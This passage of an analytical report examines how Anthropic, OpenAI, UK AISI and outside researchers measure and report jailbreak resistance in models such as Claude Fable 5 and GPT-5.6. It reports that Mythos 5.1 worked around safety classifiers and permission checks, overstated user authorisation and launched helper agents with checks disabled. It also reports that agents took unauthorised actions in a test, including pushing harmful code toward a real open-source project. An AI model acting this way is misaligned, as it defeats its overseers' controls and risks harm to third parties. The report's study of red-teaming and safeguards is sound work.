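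Anthropic also changed the terms of the bounty for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers the old questions with their grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The better information and higher top reward should have helped testers, but the lower payments gave them less reason to report an attack that worked on six of the eight questions. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

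No one in the bounty on the final design found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that passed on all eight questions. Results from earlier designs make this less reassuring. Four of the 13 attacks on the first design passed on every question, as did one of the two on the second. In the bounty on the third design, the one just before the final, no attack drew out answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty had missed them. Anthropic's blog post mentions neither the footnote nor the five universal attacks on the first two designs.

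### The tests behind Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, covers a wider range of tests and concentrates on cyberattacks. It also covers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Anthropic wrote attack tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or building ransomware, and chose ones that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete. When Fable 5 failed a task, the likely reason was therefore its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

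Many of the testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is an older, less capable model to which Anthropic had added very similar safeguards.

| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
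| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, about five more on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's classifiers, probably on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, some inconsistent blocking |
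| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful request answered |

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It could split a task into small pieces and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards. The drop to 5% is the clearest evidence in the card that the new classifiers made a difference, because Anthropic used the same attacker on every model. The 5% is still hard to judge without the number of tasks, since it could mean one success in 20 or 50 in 1,000.

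Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The comparison also needs care because an attacker who needs work of only this difficulty can use Opus 4.8 directly, where the same program succeeded on 57% of the tasks. Fable 5's classifiers keep attackers from its additional skill but don't reduce the help they can get from the older model. In fact, on most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 answers the requests to Fable 5 that the classifiers flag.

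The card also reports how the classifiers respond when nobody is trying to evade them. Anthropic ran them on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Despite the detection rate of more than 99%, the model may have done useful work for an attacker before being flagged.

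Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran the two bounties with Anthropic. The public one used the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained with the same data, but the probe read the internal activity of Opus 4.8. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks and had to be tailored to the task. The rate of two in 100,000, or 0.02 per thousand, can't be meaningfully compared with the January paper's rate, which is a quarter as high, because one completed task was enough to count here, while the January rate counts only attacks that worked on at least six questions.

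The private bounty targeted Fable 5 itself, but it was small. None of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. As in the Halden example, that puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.15% per submission, but only if the submissions were independent, which is doubtful. The testers found the bounty so hard that Anthropic began paying them by the hour to keep them interested.

Anthropic lists several limits of its testing. Bounty participants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule kept the number of private attempts low. The lack of access to the programming interface matters most, because experts with automated tools had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier Anthropic system, while participants in that system's bounty had found none.

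Among the hired firms, Trajectory Labs came closest to a serious break. Using custom software and many attempts, it got Opus 4.8, running with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version, so Anthropic's changes slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. The firm's jailbreaks for simpler tasks did not work on other tasks.

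The other firms' results are weaker evidence. Twenty hours on one task is a short test. The unnamed partner tried 30 jailbreaks on single requests and got no harmful answers, but all 30 were already public, so developers had the chance to train against them. Single requests also don't test the long operations that Anthropic worries about most.

### From the card to the launch headline

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published the same day, summarized the bounty results as "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Nothing in the card contradicts this, but a customer would probably misread it in at least two ways.

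The announcement is about Fable 5 and gives the testing hours in a passage about that model's classifiers. But the public bounty on Opus 4.8 accounts for roughly 1,000 of those hours, so nearly all the testing time seems to have gone into attacking the older model. Anthropic explains in the card that the two models' safeguards were similar but not identical, but doesn't mention this in the announcement.

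The other is the word "universal", which excludes the two narrow jailbreaks from the bounty and Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit from the headline. In a footnote to the announcement, Anthropic says that a universal jailbreak lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The card defines it as one that unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks. A method that worked on 60% of the tasks would arguably be universal under the card's definition but not the footnote's. The testers found nothing close to meeting either definition, so the difference didn't affect this result, but it could change how Anthropic describes the next one.

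Anthropic is more open in the announcement about the hired testers. It says they had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks "so far", but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The company says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

Anthropic also predicts in the card that the classifiers will withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which outsiders could test. This is a much more modest claim than a reader would infer from 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Ten experts working eight-hour days would put in 240 hours in three days, and an attacker with a good idea might need far fewer hours to defeat the classifiers.

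### What OpenAI reports instead

OpenAI chose different figures for its GPT-5.6 card, published a month later. The most prominent is 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks, or about 80 years on a single chip. This figure shows that OpenAI took the search seriously, but readers can't convert it into a bypass rate. It also doesn't measure how good the attacks were, since a poor search can run for just as long. OpenAI reports the success rate of only the best universal jailbreak that the search found, so readers can't tell how many weaker ones it found, if any.

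OpenAI also reports recall, the share of harmful cases that its monitoring system catches. For biology, it worked with outside experts on scenarios involving novel threats and used those scenarios to create six new proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Red teamers then tried to complete the tasks, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts, missing about one in 15. OpenAI calls this an early result.

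A second set of recall figures covers the monitoring system as a whole, on difficult examples that experts had checked.

| Share of harmful cases caught | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| From the model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The cybersecurity column is an example of safeguards that miss the same cases. Assuming "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, 19.4% of cases escaped both, compared with about 5% if their misses were unrelated. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. The biology checks overlap less, but the combined system still missed about four times as many cases as it would if their misses were unrelated.

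These misses are not bypasses, because OpenAI deliberately included borderline cases and the model might have refused some of the requests that the monitor missed. Recall also does not measure false alarms. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and accepts that some of this blocking will get in the way of legitimate users.

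OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its other safeguards. In one such test, attackers adapt and escalate over a long conversation, and the model's score falls if any of the attack scenarios succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI warns that the results are "directional rather than definitive", partly because allowing many attempts gives both the model and the grader more chances to make a mistake.

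In a separate test of biology refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and to 91.1% of requests that could serve good or bad ends, down from 92.6%. OpenAI describes these changes as a slight safety regression. But the model answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI could have left the declines out of the card and pointed to the classifiers, so including them makes the rest of the card somewhat more credible.

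The card gives much less detail about the findings of the four private organisations that tested the safeguards. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all of these findings before launch, but not how many there were, how severe they were or how many hours they took. They could have been two minor jailbreaks or 50 universal ones. OpenAI is more specific about the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round.

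Anthropic gives enough detail about its bounties for readers to compare effort with results, though the bounties often used a substitute model. OpenAI gives more detail about how each safeguard layer performs but very little about how often human experts succeeded. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak.

### The cards that followed

OpenAI's later publications on GPT-6 Astra give more detail about the model's own refusals. In July, OpenAI had reported only that GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched earlier models. For Astra, it gave both Astra's and Sol's refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks, and said it had worked further on the model itself after concentrating on the surrounding system for GPT-5.6.

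OpenAI also describes regression tests, in which it tries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on the new model. These tests are easy to repeat, and they catch a common failure, where a jailbreak that had been fixed works again on a new version. But like the 0% for the repaired GPT-5.6 attack, a perfect score would cover only jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks and reports that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer tasks.

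Future bypass rates for Astra will be harder to interpret because OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often for users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk. The same prompt can now succeed from one account and fail from another, so a single rate is incomplete unless OpenAI says which kind of account the testers had. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra handled a similar problem well by giving separate refusal rates with the biology classifiers on and off.

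In a later card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports bypasses that involved no outside attacker. While monitoring its own staff's use of the model, it caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with the permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The percentage comes from ordinary work in which nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught, so it isn't comparable to a bypass rate from adversarial testing.

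## What government testers report

Government testers don't sell models, and their findings are often less favorable than the developers' own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models since 2023, by agreement with their developers. It often reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, whereas a company might report a bypass rate or the number of hours in which nobody found one.

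### Why hours instead of a rate

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for each of two models. With these jailbreaks, one model complied with 98% of harmful biology requests and the other with 89%. The first model's jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert work to develop, and the second's took more than seven hours. The compliance rates alone would have hidden this difference in effort, which was the main result.

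A rate measured before the experts' breakthrough would have been no more useful, because the rate could rise to any level afterwards. Reporting only whether testers found a universal jailbreak doesn't distinguish the models either, because UK AISI had found one in every system it had tested.

If experts can break every system, safeguards mainly provide delay. The AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models postpone the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and defenders can prepare. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks similarly called Claude Fable 5's protections "speed bumps rather than barricades" and doubted that they would stop attackers with the time and money to keep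 trying.

The hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard measure only indirectly how long it will delay amateurs. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak might stop amateurs for months, or for a single day if the expert posts the method online.

### What the hours depend on

The testers' skill matters most. UK AISI's red teamers are specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though it gives no estimate. Its times therefore understate how well the safeguards protect against amateurs. A hostile state could employ equally skilled people and give them more time, so the safeguards may protect less well against a state than the times suggest.

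The time needed to defeat a safeguard also depends on the testers' access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers what it calls "grey box" access, meaning that they could see part of the system's workings. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and see the classifiers' verdicts immediately. Without this access, the same expert could need weeks instead of hours.

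Testers also get better with practice. OpenAI says its private red teams build up knowledge over many launches. The same is presumably true of UK AISI, so a shorter time to defeat a new model's safeguards may just mean that the testers have improved. Tools have a similar effect. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*. Such a tool may take months to build but only an afternoon to reuse, and a count of the hours spent on the latest model would leave out the time spent building it.

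The result also depends on when testing stops. If Halden's testers give up after 40 hours, they learn only that a jailbreak takes longer than that, which could mean 41 hours or 4,000. If they succeed, the time depends on what they count as success, since getting a model to answer single questions is usually easier than getting it to help throughout a long attack. "Hours" can also mean either labour or elapsed time. Three experts working together for two hours put in six hours of labour.

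Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If one search succeeds after six hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. Repeating the search would narrow this range, but an expert who has already found a jailbreak can't look for it afresh, and the published results give only one time per model.

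### The 40-fold difference

UK AISI does not name the two models in its 2025 comparison. It says the report is meant to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers. The models came out six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The time needed to defeat the safeguards rose about 40 times, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

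However, the two times measure different kinds of work. For Model A, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. For Model B, the expert had to invent a new and complex attack. If someone published that attack, the next expert might also need only minutes. The comparison is still evidence that Model B was better defended, since its developer had presumably blocked the easy public methods.

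It's less clear that the difference shows six months of progress, because UK AISI doesn't say whether one company made both models. If two companies did, some of the gap may come from one developer being more careful than the other. Another result from the report, in the second row of this table, shows that such differences between developers can be large.

| What differed | Easier to jailbreak | Harder to jailbreak |
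|---|---|---|
| Release date (both biology) | Model A: 10 minutes | Model B, six months later: over 7 hours |
| Developer (both recent, both biology) | 30 minutes | Roughly ten times as long |
| Type of request (same model) | Not biological: 10 minutes | Biological: 5 hours |
| Access to the model | Open-weight: 20 minutes | Well-defended closed model: 5 hours |

Luck could also account for some of the 40-fold gap. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and success is equally likely in every hour, the chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is

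$$P(\text{ratio}\ge r)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so r is 42 and the chance is about 2%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless UK AISI picked this pair from many others for its large contrast. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because under the same assumptions the 95% range for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600.

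Differences in safeguard strength between types of request may matter more to the public than differences between older and newer models. Experts needed 30 times as long to jailbreak one model for biological requests as for others. The AI Security Institute says this is because some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and because a developer can block a subject more easily when it has few harmless uses. Even within one kind of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A claim that jailbreaking now takes hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests it applies to.

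Open-weight models are even easier to attack because users run them on their own computers. They can undo the model's refusal training with little effort and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

UK AISI measured how often the same attacks, taken from a public competition on the security of AI agents, worked on many different models. It then compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a capability benchmark. Differences in capability explained less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. The low correlation shows that more capable models don't automatically have better safeguards, but it isn't direct evidence about effort because the comparison didn't measure it.

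### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, UK AISI's safeguard findings on named models appeared in the developers' own system cards. OpenAI reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. "Universal" here means that the jailbreak got prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. The card doesn't give the number of requests.

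Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes experts needed in 2025 for non-biological requests to one unnamed model. This may mean cyber safeguards had improved, but UK AISI didn't say what the 2025 requests were about, and the testers may have had different access.

OpenAI then made several changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI later changed, and the card gives no comparable time for the safeguards customers got. OpenAI also reports in the card that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-team campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's testing, so this result doesn't show that the launch version blocked UK AISI's jailbreak.

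UK AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then improved the safeguards. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also didn't seem to reduce its performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

OpenAI summarizes the rounds together and doesn't say how many there were or how long each jailbreak took. The times for each round would have been useful, because a steady rise would suggest that the repairs were working. Constant times would be harder to interpret. The testers learned more about the system in each round, which should have made them faster, so the same times could hide a real improvement.

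OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to "reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. It makes a stronger claim about its private testers' findings, saying it mitigated all of them before launch. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. That forecast is more informative than the repairs, because a new universal jailbreak had followed every earlier set of improvements.

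### Two governments on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave UK AISI the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and printed the institute's findings, in its own words, in the system card. The testers combined manual and automated attacks with probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single requests about offensive cyber work, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days they extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model used tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They couldn't reliably get it to finish a whole long task, but they were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

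Without UK AISI's findings, the card would have made the safeguards look stronger against single requests. Anthropic's unnamed partner had tried only public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to such requests. UK AISI looked for a new method, as a determined attacker would, and took only a few hours to develop one that worked.

In the passage that Anthropic printed, UK AISI says that the time and effort spent on Fable 5 don't measure the relative robustness of its safeguards and aren't directly comparable with UK AISI's tests of other models. Fable 5's two days and partial success, compared with six hours for GPT-5.5, therefore don't show that Fable 5 was much harder to break. The testing window was short, and the testers had to adapt their methods substantially to long tasks of a kind that was new to them.

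Some of the two days went into adapting methods the institute could reuse, so the time probably makes Fable 5 look stronger than it was. Because the testing window was short, nobody knows whether complete success was another day or another month away. Access may also have differed. OpenAI lists what UK AISI could see inside GPT-5.6's safeguards, but Anthropic's card has no such list for this test. Fable 5 may still have been the harder model to break, but the published times aren't enough to tell.

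On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that no one had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A US government order had kept the model offline for all users since 12 June, which may partly explain why no one had found one. In September, Anthropic instead reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. The September statement could therefore be true even if UK AISI had by then completed a universal jailbreak that took great skill to find.

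The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the ones Anthropic strengthened in June. Anthropic reported CAISI's judgement in one sentence of its June post, which says that the centre's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The post doesn't say how long they tested, what access they had, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded or what they compared the safeguards with.

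The British and American findings needn't conflict. Safeguards that specialists only partly defeated in two days may well be extraordinarily strong by the standards of 2025, when some models' safeguards failed within minutes. But the British account is more useful to a bank worried about attackers. The bank can see that getting single answers took a few hours and that long attacks remained unreliable, and can then decide whether that is good enough, which it can't do from the phrase "extraordinarily strong" alone.

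The American judgement is also available only in Anthropic's paraphrase. It appeared in a post announcing that the government had lifted its order, when the company had a strong incentive to reassure customers. CAISI does publish other kinds of work, such as a joint assessment with UK AISI, released in July 2026, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### A model withheld from testing

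On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Soon afterwards, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, but had given access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. UK officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist trend among American AI companies. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment by publication.

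*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes an incident from a few weeks earlier that may be relevant. During a UK AISI cyber test with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. Nobody has confirmed that this is why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK testers, and American testers reportedly had access, which suggests that it can't be the whole explanation.

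The most direct loss is time to fix weaknesses. Ticong notes that UK AISI had previously received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and classifier data, and that Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the findings. The institute could still find a weakness after release, but by then attackers could be using it.

The Fable 5 card has a section on UK AISI's attempts to break the safeguards. The robustness chapter of the 5.1 card has no such section and instead describes tests by Anthropic and outside companies. The press reports concern Mythos 5.1, but the missing results matter more for Fable 5.1, which the general public can use. UK AISI had a partly successful attack on Fable 5 in June, and readers can't tell from the 5.1 card whether that attack would work on Fable 5.1.

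Without a government tester, the developer also has more control over what counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired, reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that all 11 relied on requests its policy allows. Its reasons are detailed and may be right, but readers have only Anthropic's account of the dispute. By contrast, UK AISI was able to state its own findings in the Fable 5 card and add a warning about how to read them.

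UK AISI has continued to test other companies' models. A UK government spokesperson told ITPro that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but did not say whether the tests covered the model's safeguards. Most such results do not appear on the institute's own blog. From May to late October 2026, no title in the institute's index mentioned a jailbreak test of a named commercial model. Two posts from 26 October deal with other kinds of safeguard, both in biology. One describes a test of whether developers can keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight protein models by removing certain data before training. The method worked and was selective, but further training by a user might undo it. The other is about whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on restricting access to the originals.

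## How outsiders check a developer's claims

Someone who doubts a published bypass rate can buy access to the model, attack it and compare the results. They need no special permission, but they can't see which safeguards stopped them or what the company's own testers tried. They can also rely on an organisation that the company has allowed to see evidence it keeps from the public. That evidence may include both of these details, but the public then has to trust the organisation's assessment.

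### An outside test of two Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in June 2026. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, worked independently of Anthropic and used the models' standard programming interface. An open-weight model that doesn't refuse harmful work wrote the attack prompts. When an automated scorer flagged an answer as harmful, three judge models from different companies graded it again, and the attack counted as a success if at least two agreed that the answer was harmful.

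| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Branching search through many rewordings | 901 of 7,826 (11.5%) | 477 of 7,826 (6.1%) |
| Repeated rewording after each refusal | 347 of 4,346 (8.0%) | 162 of 3,766 (4.3%) |
| Persuasion, without feedback | 287 of 7,826 (3.7%) | 42 of 7,826 (0.5%) |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 85 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 21 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

Franco calls these rates per attempt, but for the two rewording attacks an "attempt" is a whole attack on one request and can involve dozens of prompts, so those rates are per request, like Halden's 31%. For the fixed disguises, each request counts six times, once per disguise. The repeated rewording attack covered only some of the subjects, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, because a software error stopped the run.

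Franco concludes that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", and the counts support this. The paper also argues that, with millions of interactions a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful answers. That conclusion would require knowing how many users run attacks like these, because the rates measure the success of a persistent attack program and most users aren't attacking anything.

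### Why 6.1% doesn't confirm Anthropic's 5%

Anthropic's own test and Franco's measured different things. Anthropic's automated attacker had to finish a piece of offensive cyber work, while Franco's needed only one answer that the judges considered harmful, on subjects ranging from ransomware to insults, copyright and medical advice. Against Fable 5, Anthropic's attacker completed 5% of short cyber tasks and Franco's most successful attack achieved 6.1%, but the similarity is a coincidence. For Opus 4.8, the same two tests gave 57% and 11.5%.

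The two tests overlap on cybersecurity, which accounts for about 730 of Franco's requests. The branching search succeeded on 83 of these against Opus 4.8 and on 3 against Fable 5. That fits Anthropic's evidence that Fable 5's new classifiers made a large difference, and is the closest the study comes to confirming anything in the system card. But Franco says the study doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring. A customer can't see whether a classifier or the model's own refusal training stopped a request, so the lower rate could be due to either.

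The study can't contradict Anthropic's headline claim about universal jailbreaks either. The attack program wrote new prompts for each request, so the 477 successes against Fable 5 could all be narrow jailbreaks. The figures don't show whether any of those prompts would have worked on other requests. Anthropic's claim also covers only what its testers found in roughly 1,000 hours, so it would remain true if someone else later found a universal jailbreak.

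The study mostly extends Anthropic's testing instead of repeating it. It shows that a program working without a human expert can get harmful answers on many subjects that Anthropic's cyber tests didn't cover. A company choosing a model for a public chat service may care more about those subjects than about exploits.

### Regrading the same models

A later edition of Franco's paper adds Fable 5.1 and replaces the judges. The most lenient of the three original judges had confirmed 99–100% of the apparent successes, so an answer needed only one more vote to count. Now at least four of five judges must agree. For the branching search, the success rate fell from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5. Fable 5 still did better, but the June figures for both models were based on the more lenient standard.

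The new edition also reports that, across the branching search and the persuasion attack, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 on only 56.1%. Among attempts that returned text, the branching search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco reads this as a difference in how often the models decline to engage. Some of the empty responses may have come from Anthropic's classifiers, in which case the study did partly test the production safeguards. An empty response doesn't help an attacker, whatever its cause, so the success rate across all attempts is the better guide to what an attacker would get. The rate among attempts that returned text is more useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if the model became less cautious.

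Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. On the two attacks that Franco ran on all three models, the combined rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Most of the increase between the two Fable models came from persuasion, which rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. However, Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 and didn't rerun Fable 5 with it. The paper therefore treats the direction of the change as better supported than its size.

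Fable 5.1 remained strong on cybersecurity, where the branching search succeeded on 8 requests. The result doesn't contradict what Anthropic says about cyber misuse, but it would surprise a customer who assumed that a newer version is safer in every respect. Outside testers are well placed to find changes like this because they can run the same attacks on each release and choose subjects the developer doesn't emphasise.

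Outsiders still may not be testing the same system as the developer. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says its comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. An outsider who repeats a test six months later could get a different result even if nobody made a mistake.

### The report behind the public summary

Outsiders can test a product's safeguards by attacking it, but this can't reveal which results the company chose not to publish. When OpenAI summarised its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards, it had good reason to leave out details that would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether the summary also leaves out results that would be embarrassing but safe to publish.

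Choosing among accurate results is enough to mislead. Suppose Halden's true bypass rate is 5%, and it runs five tests of 100 requests each. Each test has about a 12% chance of showing a rate of 2% or less. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1-(1-0.118)^5\approx 47\%$$

If Halden publishes only the best of its five tests, it has almost an even chance of reporting 2% or less without writing anything false. An assessor who can see all five results would notice at once that Halden had published only the lowest.

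Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

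Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage falls into one. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

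OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

So far, these agreements mostly cover questions other than bypass rates. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. The safeguards here protect the company from its own models, while a bypass rate measures how well a product's safeguards hold up against users who try to get around them.

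Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

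At Anthropic, outside evaluation could more easily extend to misuse safeguards. The company cites the need for stronger safeguards as a reason for having evaluators, and SecureBio has tested biology safeguards for OpenAI. But in its first major assessment under the new terms, METR looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Assessor and company | What the company can keep out of the report |
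|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in predefined sensitive categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings, including those the public doesn't see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

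These terms would suit a test of misuse safeguards fairly well. An assessor could publish how many jailbreaks testers found and how long each took, withhold the prompts, and say whether the company had removed anything that mattered to the conclusion. A ban on publishing results for internal models would be harder to accept if the company later released the same model publicly.

OpenAI also gives outside researchers narrower access than it first suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman promised them "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose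 credible partners, but considers Altman's promise unfulfilled.

### What redaction does to a finding

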